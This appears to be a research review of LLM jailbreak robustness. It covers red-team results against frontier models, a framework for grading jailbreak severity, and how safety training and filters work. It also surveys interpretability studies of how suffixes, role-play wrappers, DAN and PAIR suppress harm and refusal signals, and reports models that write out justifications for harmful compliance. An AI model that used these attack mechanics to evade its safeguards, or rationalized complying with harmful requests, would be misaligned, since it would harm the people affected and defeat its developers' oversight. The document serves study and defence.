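A model that withstands 1,500 attacks may still fall to another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before its launch, some of them within hours. AISI's blog has no post on these tests. The result comes from OpenAI's system card, a public safety report that the company issued in July, as summarized in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by a security vendor. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find and exploit software flaws, and they didn't appear to make it less skilled. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported. (A different AISI report, which Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find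 Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, covered in August, concerns actions that nobody had asked for, in tests with the misuse filters off.)

AISI's finding is compatible with FAR.AI's because the two groups used different kinds of attack. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It left out adaptive methods, which adjust the attack to a particular model's responses, because running them for every attack and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. AISI has published one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it says generates universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences. AISI may not have used it on GPT-5.6 Sol, but human testers also learn from failed attempts.

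The timing also differed. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, while FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had responded to AISI's reports. FAR.AI may have faced stronger defences partly because AISI had already broken through the earlier ones.

Tests of the previous model, GPT-5.5, had similarly mixed results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but AISI's expert testers found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work up to GPT-5, Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested, although better safeguards had made this much harder. It seems safest to say that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist low-effort, widely available attacks, and that a skilled team with time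 to adapt has broken at least one of them.

Evidence about newer models comes mostly from other tests, whose scores aren't comparable with FAR.AI's. The security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its August index, which fits FAR.AI's ordering. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after FAR.AI's tests, and F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave it a security score of 94.68, compared with 98.01 for Fable 5. In a later edition, F5 placed Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31. If that score is reliable, SpaceXAI went from the bottom of the index to near the top within a few releases.

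### Rating the seriousness of a jailbreak

Counting universal jailbreaks treats them as equally bad. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, was taking comments on a draft framework for rating the ones that concern cybersecurity. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes it, each jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 on four factors:

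| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | About as capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs huge computing budgets or privileged access | Anyone can look it up |

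The first two factors measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The scores add up to an overall rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other factors can change it. A trick that gets a model to help with something criminals can already buy cheaply won't rate highly, however easy the trick is to find. FAR.AI's cheap attacks would probably score high for ease of discovery, since their parts mostly came from public sources. Their overall rating is unknown because FAR.AI didn't measure capability gain.

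Like the criteria that Anthropic proposed after the Fable 5 dispute, the four factors leave out what the model intended or recognized. SecurityBrief UK reports an example from Anthropic's draft about Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone disclosed it, the capability gain would have been large. If a model finds it today, the gain is zero, because ordinary scanners find it too. The jailbreak would get a different rating even if the model did exactly the same thing in both cases. The Forum's draft also uses a moving baseline, which is sensible for deciding which flaws to fix first.

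### Where resistance comes from

Developers can make a jailbreak less likely to succeed by broadening safety training, teaching the model to reason about written rules, and adding external safeguards.

Broader training addresses mismatched generalization by covering more of the ways people might ask. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained on real, synthetic and partly synthetic examples based on threat scenarios, and added examples near the boundaries where earlier models had refused too little or too much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how hard it is to reduce both kinds of error at once. On the most severe biology requests, the share of acceptable replies fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biology requests, the share that the models didn't needlessly refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

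The second approach, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about the policy before it answers. The developer gives a model the policy text with a request and has it reason about how the rules apply. Another model picks out the good examples, and the developer trains on them with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules without having them in the prompt. This could help against framing attacks in particular, because a model that first writes out what the user is really asking for has a chance to decide to refuse before it starts its answer. Timm and colleagues report that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak.

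External safeguards, such as the classifiers around Fable 5, can stop a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give. Input filters examine the user's message, and output filters examine the reply. A developer can also monitor the model's private reasoning, which may reveal a harmful answer that the final text disguises in code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a second check determines whether to block it.

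These layers help most when they fail on different prompts. OpenAI says it trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers for this reason. Timm and colleagues think more than a year of work on layered defences explains why Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems did best. That is plausible, but they tested finished products from outside, without removing layers one at a time, so they can't show which layer made the difference.

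### Separating the model from its filters

FAR.AI sent its attacks through the same kind of interface that paying customers use, and companies usually put extra defences behind it. The outcome therefore depends on both the model and its filters:

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model would write it) × P(filters miss it | model would write it)

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers show how much the second factor can matter. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. If the model behaved the same way in both conditions, the classifiers let through about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (0.044 / 0.86 ≈ 0.05). An unfiltered product whose model complied with only 4.4% of the prompts would look equally secure to an outside tester, even though the model in the filtered product would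 comply with most of them on its own.

OpenAI also tests its models with the production safeguards removed, and calls the result one layer of robustness. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, the revised versions of Sol and Luna, a smaller model in the same family, also performed much like recent predecessors. Yet OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without the safeguards on OpenAI's developer interface, Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous biological information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. Much of the recent improvement in OpenAI's product may therefore have come from safeguards outside the model.

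The same attacks succeeded on some systems and failed on others, so the wording of a prompt can't fully explain a jailbreak. A filter can block an answer that the model was about to give, and wider training can make a refusal more likely. Either could explain why attacks that worked on Grok failed on Fable 5, so there is no need to assume that Fable 5 was more determined to refuse.

The pattern across domains also fits training or filtering better than a stronger general resolve to keep the rules. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version of Grok and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many for Grok 4.5 as before, or more. If the new version had become more determined to keep its rules in general, we would expect some improvement in those domains too. A targeted change to its biology training or filters would explain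 the result more simply, although confirming this would require knowing SpaceXAI's methods.

Models resist jailbreaks better when they reason for longer. This is the best evidence for something like resolve, because we would expect the same pattern from an agent that checks requests against its rules. But Timm and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may help either because the model has more opportunity to notice the trick or because an external monitor has more reasoning to examine. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same attacks at several reasoning levels with the monitors switched off.

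## What happens inside the model when a refusal gives way?

A jailbroken reply doesn't show whether the model detected that the request was harmful. Researchers who have a copy of the model can partly find out by reading the numbers it computes while producing the reply. They can also change those numbers partway through and see whether the reply changes.

### Finding a direction in a model's activations

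A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and the next layer updates that list using the token and those before it. These numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt.

Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers, so researchers look for patterns across many prompts. The standard method takes two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracts the average activation for one set from the average for the other. In the notation of Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, slightly simplified, this is

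v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

The first sum runs over the harmful requests D⁺ and the second over the harmless requests D⁻. The term h(x) is the activation for prompt x at a chosen layer and token. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then v would be (4, 0), because the two averages differ only in the first number. Researchers call v a direction because they can picture a list of numbers as an arrow in space.

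A direction lets researchers measure how strongly a new prompt shows the pattern. They can also intervene by steering, which adds some multiple of v to the activations as the model runs, or by ablation, which removes whatever part of the activations lies along v:

steering: h′ = h + a·v

ablation: h′ = h − (h · u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1

These interventions matter because a pattern can accompany refusals without contributing to them. If ablating it stops the refusals, it was contributing.

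In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which most later work builds on, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to refusals in 13 open chat models. They compared the models' activations on harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. Removing the resulting direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They also found that adversarial suffixes suppress this direction, which helps explain how a meaningless string can stop a refusal.

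Their result left open whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two sets of prompts differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model is about to refuse. If the direction represents harmfulness, a suffix works by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless. If it represents refusal, the model may still represent the request as harmful while answering it.

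### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied refusal in three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first found that deleting the markers the chat template places after a request made the models refuse harmful requests less often. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The models process the whole request before they reach those markers, so part of the refusal seemed to form while they were processing the markers.

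They therefore compared activations at two tokens, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Activations at either token can carry information about the entire request. For each token, they computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which average the activations were closer to when the model made a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

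At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the activations grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse. This is not very surprising, because the model computes the first word of its reply from the activations at that token. The grouping at the end of the request is more informative, since it suggests that the model had often classified the request correctly even when it then gave the wrong kind of reply.

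Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction by subtracting averages at the end of the request, and a refusal direction by subtracting them at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. Yet steering along either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the best setting produced refusals 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

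Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmless request is then "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Steering along a direction that makes the request seem more harmful should change the answer to "Certainly". If the direction only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should stay "No".

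The results fit this reasoning. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests led the models to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. So a model can become more or less likely to refuse without changing its answer about whether the request is harmful.

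Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the text before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to adjust the question's wording for each model, since these small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request. These choices make the exact percentages hard to interpret, but they don't easily explain why the two directions pushed the answers in opposite ways.

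### Which jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then built a simple detector and ran it on prompts that had jailbroken the models. The detector labels a prompt harmful if, averaged over the layers, its activations at the end of the request are closer to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones. The table gives the share of successful jailbreak prompts that the detector still labelled harmful.

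| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template, such as a role to play | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

The result suggests that suffixes weaken refusal but leave the harm signal mostly unchanged. With persuasive rewording, however, between a quarter and more than half of the successful prompts registered as harmless. In those cases the model seems to have misjudged the request, so it makes little sense to say that it knowingly broke a rule. This doesn't settle whether being persuaded in this way counts as responding to reasons.

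The perfect scores for Llama 2 are somewhat suspect, because a detector that raises many false alarms will also catch most jailbreaks. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of user messages, the detector built from Llama 2 labelled nearly two thirds of the safe messages as harmful. The versions built from Llama 3 and Qwen2 missed about two thirds of the unsafe messages. They improved greatly on another collection once the researchers added about 50 examples of the relevant kind, which suggests that a single "harm" direction covers only the kinds of harm used to find it. Consistent with this, the harmfulness directions for different categories, such as violence and illegal activity, differed from each other much more than the refusal directions did.

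The harm signal also persisted when training changed the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The model began to answer new harmful requests, but its harm signal for those requests hardly changed.

### What a role-play wrapper changes

Role-play jailbreaks are a useful test because they don't disguise the request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studied four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B) using four "wrappers", which surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for answering. The wrappers present the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical case analysis.

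For each harmful request from two standard collections, they also wrote a harmless request on the same topic, in the same grammatical form and asking for the same kind of output. This is better than comparing bomb questions with recipe questions, where a difference in activations might reflect only the topic.

Averaged over the four wrappers, refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4%, depending on the model and the collection, to between 0% and 10.4%. The researchers then took the requests that a model refused without the wrapper but not with it, and measured how far apart the harmful and harmless versions were inside the model. Call the average difference between the versions r without the wrapper and δ with it. Their score is

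ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the wrapper left the difference as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction. For example, if r were (4, 0) and δ were (3, 1), ρ would be 12/16, or 0.75.

In the later layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the score on one collection was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens where the reply begins. On the other collection, the scores were 0.79 to 0.85 over the request and 0.17 to 0.25 over the template. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". They propose that a relay normally passes the harm signal on to the refusal, but don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

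When a model kept refusing despite the wrapper, the score at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30 on the first collection, but still far below 1. The wrapper therefore weakened the signal even when the jailbreak failed, and successful and failed jailbreaks differed in how much of the signal remained. This resembles a quantity crossing a threshold, as in the toy calculation with logits, although a decision could also depend on a threshold.

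Qwen3 refused none of the wrapped requests, so it offered no such comparison. Its scores for the jailbroken requests followed the same pattern.

Part of the contrast between the two places follows from how these models process text. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so instructions placed after the request can't affect the activations at the request. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have lowered the score there, but it mostly stayed high.

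The measurements have a second confound. In Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts included a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the wrapped prompts left it out. The missing message could have contributed to the fall in refusals and the change in activations. Gemma's template doesn't allow system messages, so neither version had one, and the pattern was the same, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 where the reply begins. The missing message is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern in general, but we can't tell from this how much it mattered in the other models.

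A separate experiment kept the system message constant and tried every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions. Averaged across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, plain requests produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Adding only the persona raised this rate by 3.7 percentage points, only the scenario by 5.4, and only the instructions by 12.5. The parts reinforced each other: the scenario and instructions together brought the rate to 65.8%, and all three parts brought it to 80.2%. Language models labelled the answers without an independent human audit, and many labels were uncertain, so the large increases are more reliable than the finer differences.

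### Restoring the refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the weakened signal contributes to the jailbreak by trying to restore it. They left the wrapped prompt unchanged and added r − δ, the missing part of the difference, to the activations where the reply begins. If the weakening helps cause the compliance, the refusals should return.

Restoring the refusal signal often made the models refuse again. With the best settings, Llama refused every request that the wrappers had got it to answer, and Gemma refused between 76% and 100%, depending on the wrapper. In Qwen3, restoring the signal raised refusals by at least 99 percentage points for two wrappers on one collection, but by only 0.2 points for the military wrapper. Removing the signal when harmful requests had no wrapper stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

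These results are best cases, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths and tested each repair on the same requests they had used to construct it. They present this part as exploratory. In a later experiment, they fixed the settings in advance and used new requests. Steering the activations toward their average state without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models when the prompt had no persona. The effects were much less consistent when it had one.

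In the later experiment, the same steering also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. An edit that restores the model's response to harm should mainly affect harmful requests, but in Gemma, at least, this one acted more like a general push toward refusing.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested a narrower intervention on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They identified three heads in one layer of Llama and replaced their outputs with those from the same prompt without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, and refusals of harmless requests changed by at most 0.4 points. However, only 14.3% of the model's replies to those harmless requests were rated useful even before the edit, so the small change in refusals doesn't establish that the edit preserves good answers. Putting the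 scenario's version of these outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so the three heads are one influence among several.

The repair experiments show that the internal changes help cause the jailbreak, because changing activations just before the reply can restore the refusal without changing the prompt. But the experiments don't settle the question of intent, because they don't show whether the changes are part of weighing up the request or a simple loss of signal.

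### One mechanism or several

A single description of the model's state might cover all jailbreaks if they all weakened refusal in the same way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found some evidence that they do. They extracted directions for different types of jailbreak, and subtracting the direction for one type could also make dissimilar types less effective. They suggested that jailbreaks share a mechanism, and that effective ones reduce the model's perception of harm.

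Zhao and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second suggestion. Studies of this kind usually measure activations at the very end of the prompt, where the signal mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. A successful jailbreak will look like a harmless request there because the model is about to answer both, so the similarity is not good evidence that the model mistook the harmful request for a harmless one.

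There is also evidence against a shared mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the results on five open models. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. On attack types included in their training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers left one attack type out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often a probe did worse than random guessing. Results were consistently better only for Ministral 8B, which had little safety training.

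Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. The probes may instead have partly learned shortcuts. Some attacks succeed far more often than others, so a probe could predict well by recognizing an attack's style, which wouldn't help with a new style. Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Steering toward predicted success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, so the probes had learned at least something that affects behaviour. Probes that could learn curved boundaries had larger and more reliable effects than probes limited to a single straight direction. The subtraction method may therefore miss part of what makes a jailbreak work.

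The two sets of results may be compatible. Different attacks could change different things early in the model but still weaken refusal in the same way where the reply begins. A probe trained on the early changes from one attack would then fail on another, while an edit made where the reply begins would work against several attacks.

Chua and colleagues found more direct evidence in Llama 3.1 8B that jailbreaks work in different ways. The persona attack DAN left the harm signal active and suppressed the refusal signal, much like the role-play wrappers. An attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both signals, so the model represented the prompt in nearly the same way as a harmless one. PAIR, which uses another language model to keep rewording the request, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still answered.

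The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with any simple account, including the researchers' statement that successful attacks suppress refusal before the reply begins. An active refusal signal evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. Either the refusal direction captures only part of what produces refusals, or something else in those prompts outweighed it.

### Recognition that comes too late

A model may also begin to comply before it has recognized the topic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The prompt hid the name of something dangerous in the first letters of the words in an innocent phrase, then asked the model to put the letters together and say how to make it. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and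 estimated how these features influenced each other.

Separate parts of the model supplied the letters, and nothing in it represented the whole word until the word appeared in the reply. By then the model had begun a sentence that led into instructions. Features connected with grammar made the model more likely to finish that sentence, and it refused when it began the next one. When the researchers weakened these features, the model was more likely to refuse earlier.

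This is the clearest case of a jailbreak without any decision to break a rule. The model started to comply before it had identified the request, and it refused soon after identifying it. But this is only one prompt, and the tracing method captures only part of a model's computation. We also can't generalize from it to role-play jailbreaks, where the harmful request is visible from the beginning.

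Late signals are also common in jailbreaks that continue to the end. Chua and colleagues measured activations over the first 32 tokens of jailbroken replies. For DAN and PAIR, the harm and refusal signals were by then as strong as in ordinary harmful text, but the model kept writing. For the code attack, the signals were weaker but present. The researchers say the model "knows what it is producing" but fails to turn this into a refusal.

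That may be too strong. The response-side harm direction comes from comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it will respond to the harmfulness of the text itself. Any model that predicts text well has to keep track of what the text is about, even when it is continuing a villain's speech in a novel. The signal is evidence that the model represents the content of its reply, but not that it represents the reply as something it shouldn't write.

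Chua and colleagues also tried to connect the two signals. They trained models to activate the harm and refusal signals together, in both the prompt and the reply, and the average success rate of attacks fell to less than a quarter of its former level. This fits the idea that the models had a usable harm signal that was poorly connected to refusal. But the training also included ordinary practice in refusing, which may explain some of the improvement.

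### Does a harm signal amount to knowledge?

Showing that a model knows a request is harmful takes more evidence than showing that it represents the harm, and showing that it knowingly broke the rule takes further evidence still.

A signal that researchers can decode may play no part in what the model does. Suppose an airport scanner records the outline of a knife while nobody is looking at the screen. An investigator could recover the image later, but it didn't influence the decision to let the bag through. Similarly, a probe may predict harm from a model's activations even if the model didn't use that information when it responded.

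Steering along the harmfulness direction changes a model's answer about whether a request is harmful, and in Llama 3 it usually causes a refusal. So the model can use this signal, and it probably does in ordinary refusals. It is unclear whether the model also uses it during a successful jailbreak. The role-play results suggest that the signal has much less influence by the time the reply begins. If so, the model may be able to say that the request is harmful if asked, but not use that knowledge when it replies.

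Researchers could test this more directly by removing the harm signal during a successful jailbreak. If the answer stayed the same, the signal was not affecting it, and the model would have complied in the same way with a request it represented as harmless. If the answer changed, for instance by losing its warnings or becoming more detailed, the signal was still affecting what the model wrote.

Representing harm is also different from representing a prohibition. The experiments compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so they find a signal for harm. A model could register that a topic is dangerous without representing that it must not help. The refusal direction isn't good evidence that a model represents the prohibition, since it seems to reflect an inclination to refuse more than a belief about what the rules require. Deliberate rule-breaking would require a representation of the prohibition,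 but the activation studies provide good evidence only for a representation of harm, and only in some jailbreaks. Knowledge is also only one of the conditions that philosophers place on intention.

Most of these results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger models. Chowdhury and colleagues ran one check on Llama 3.1 70B, where a wrapper raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. In the jailbroken cases, the score averaged over all layers was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 where the reply begins, so the pattern held at that size. OpenAI's use of activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the activations of much stronger models also contain detectable signs of harmful content, but it doesn't show how those signs relate to refusal.

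Many newer models also write a reasoning trace before they answer, which changes where a refusal could fail. When Chowdhury and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3, the wrappers still produced harmful answers to 91.1% of the requests in one collection and 87.9% in the other. The harm signal was again weak at the start of the model's output, but the output now began with the reasoning, hundreds of tokens before the answer. The model could have registered the harm, or the rule, anywhere in those tokens.

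## What does it mean when a model writes that a request is harmful and then complies?

Some models write in their reasoning trace that a request is dangerous or forbidden, give a reason for going ahead, and then produce the harmful answer. Readers can see this recognition in the text without using a probe. Notes like these would be strong evidence that a person acted deliberately, but they are weaker evidence about a model because it might have complied regardless of what it wrote beforehand.

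### Playing heroes and villains

Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, studied such traces in role-play jailbreaks, using a benchmark they call MD-Trace. It has 80 characters at four moral levels: paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Jack Sparrow, and villains such as Voldemort. From 60 harmful tasks, the researchers built five scenes for each character, or 400 cases in all. In the main condition, another language model rewrote each task to suit the character while keeping the harmful goal. Eight models played the characters and also received the tasks without any character. These are the attack success rates for five of them:

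| Model | No character | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

For most models, playing a virtuous character lowered the rate of harmful answers and playing a villain raised it. Egoists were nearly as risky as villains, and riskier for Llama, so a character doesn't have to be malicious to raise the rate. Virtuous characters didn't always lower it, since CoSER-8B, a model built for role-play, gave harmful answers to 3.9% of the tasks without a character and 12% when playing a paragon.

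The characters had different tasks, which could have explained the differences between them, so Qin and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-32B. Without a character, both the paragons' and the villains' tasks had a 60% success rate. When the researchers swapped the two sets of tasks, the rate fell from 27% to 18% for paragons and stayed at 59% for villains. So the gap between paragons and villains comes from the character. Its size is less certain, because 59% is well below the villains' 86% in the main experiment and no higher than the rate without a character. Qin and colleagues warn against merging the two sets of figures.

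A model could produce these results without deciding to break a rule. Superman would refuse to help with a crime and Voldemort might not, so a model that only wrote what the character would say would refuse as Superman and comply as Voldemort. The traces are more interesting evidence.

### What the models wrote before answering

Four of the eight models produced traces that the researchers could read. An automated judge recorded whether each trace identified the request as harmful, illegal or against policy, and whether it contained any of eight types of justification. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 samples by hand, and the paper reports 97% agreement on the justifications. High agreement is easier to reach when most types are rare, as seven of the eight were here.

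In the villain scenes, the traces contained a mention of the risk in 54% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. The remaining type, which the researchers call "moral justification", appeared in 73% of cases on average.

In the paper's full table, the headline 92% rate of moral justification is for one model, Qwen3-32B. The rate was 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 94% for Qwen3-8B and only 17% for GPT-OSS-20B, so the 73% average doesn't describe any of the four well. The 92% is also a share of all Qwen3-32B's villain scenes, and the model noted the risk in only 66% of them. Together with the 86% attack success rate, these figures imply that Qwen3-32B noted the risk, justified complying and then complied in between 44% and 66% of the scenes.

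GPT-OSS-20B noted the risk most often, justified compliance least often (in 17% of villain scenes) and gave harmful answers in only 4%. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to apply a written policy in its trace. This suggests that recognizing a risk can lead to refusal when training has connected the two. A justification also doesn't guarantee compliance. Subtracting the 4% from the 17% shows that in at least 13% of the scenes, GPT-OSS-20B wrote a justification and then gave no harmful answer. For Qwen3-8B, the same subtraction gives at least 20%.

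As with the activation signals, writing that a request is harmful is different from writing that it is prohibited. The judge's question about risk combines the two, while a later paper, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), codes them separately.

### The analogy with moral disengagement

The types of justification come from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm without condemning themselves. They may claim the harm serves a higher purpose, use a euphemism for it, say they were following orders, play down the consequences, or blame the victim. In his theory, people have moral standards that would normally stop them, and these justifications keep the standards from applying.

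Qin and colleagues had to adapt the categories for language models, and "moral justification" changed the most. Bandura used the term for appeals to a higher moral purpose. The judge looked for an argument that the model must comply to stay true to its character, which is not a moral reason in the ordinary sense. Because the prompt instructed the model to stay in character, a trace with this label may show a model following its instructions and restating them as a reason.

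Another of the researchers' categories, the excuse that harm doesn't matter because the scene is fictional, appeared in only 4.5% of villain scenes on average. In a different setting, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found explicit reasoning about harm in 11% to 57% of runs in which models carried out an attack, often with a statement that the targets were simulated. Someone who sincerely believes that a target is simulated isn't knowingly hurting anybody, so what a model writes after mentioning harm can matter as much as the mention itself.

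Labels taken from psychology can also assume an answer to the question. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for classifying traces, has a category called motivated reasoning, defined as reaching a charitable view of the user's intent in order to comply. But a judge who reads the text can see only that the charitable view came before the compliance. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), a judge labelled 98% to 99% of models' reasons for going ahead with a product launch as rationalization. One of those reasons, that a documentation error affecting no users didn't justify a delay, seems fair. The paper acknowledges that the label can overstate what its criterion detects.

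Qin and colleagues say they use Bandura's theory to classify what models write and don't claim that the models have intentions. The theory explains how people get around their own conscience. Applying it fully to a model would require more than finding the same words in the trace; it would require evidence that the model has a standard and that the justification switches it off.

### Reading the trace as a record of a decision

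Still, these traces follow the sequence we would expect from a decision. The model identifies a risk, weighs it against something else, and acts on the result. To test whether the traces merely rationalize the replies, Qin and colleagues hid the replies and had another judge predict from the trace alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right in 93.5% of cases. The researchers conclude that the traces are more than rationalizations and contain information relevant to the decision.

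A reasoning trace can let us predict the answer accurately without having influenced it. A press officer's draft could let us predict a minister's announcement just as accurately, even if the minister had decided before the officer started writing. If the model was already likely to comply when it began its trace, that tendency could have produced both the justification and the answer.

A model may also write such justifications because it learned in pretraining from many accounts of people excusing what they were about to do. A villain in a novel often admits that his plan is wicked and explains why he will carry it out anyway, so a model playing a villain is likely to write that kind of speech even if it has no reservations to overcome. This would explain the wording of the trace, though the words might still affect what the model writes next.

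*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on. One common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and compares the answers with and without it. A trace is unfaithful if it never mentions a hint that changed the answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier work found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Other tests give higher scores. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size.

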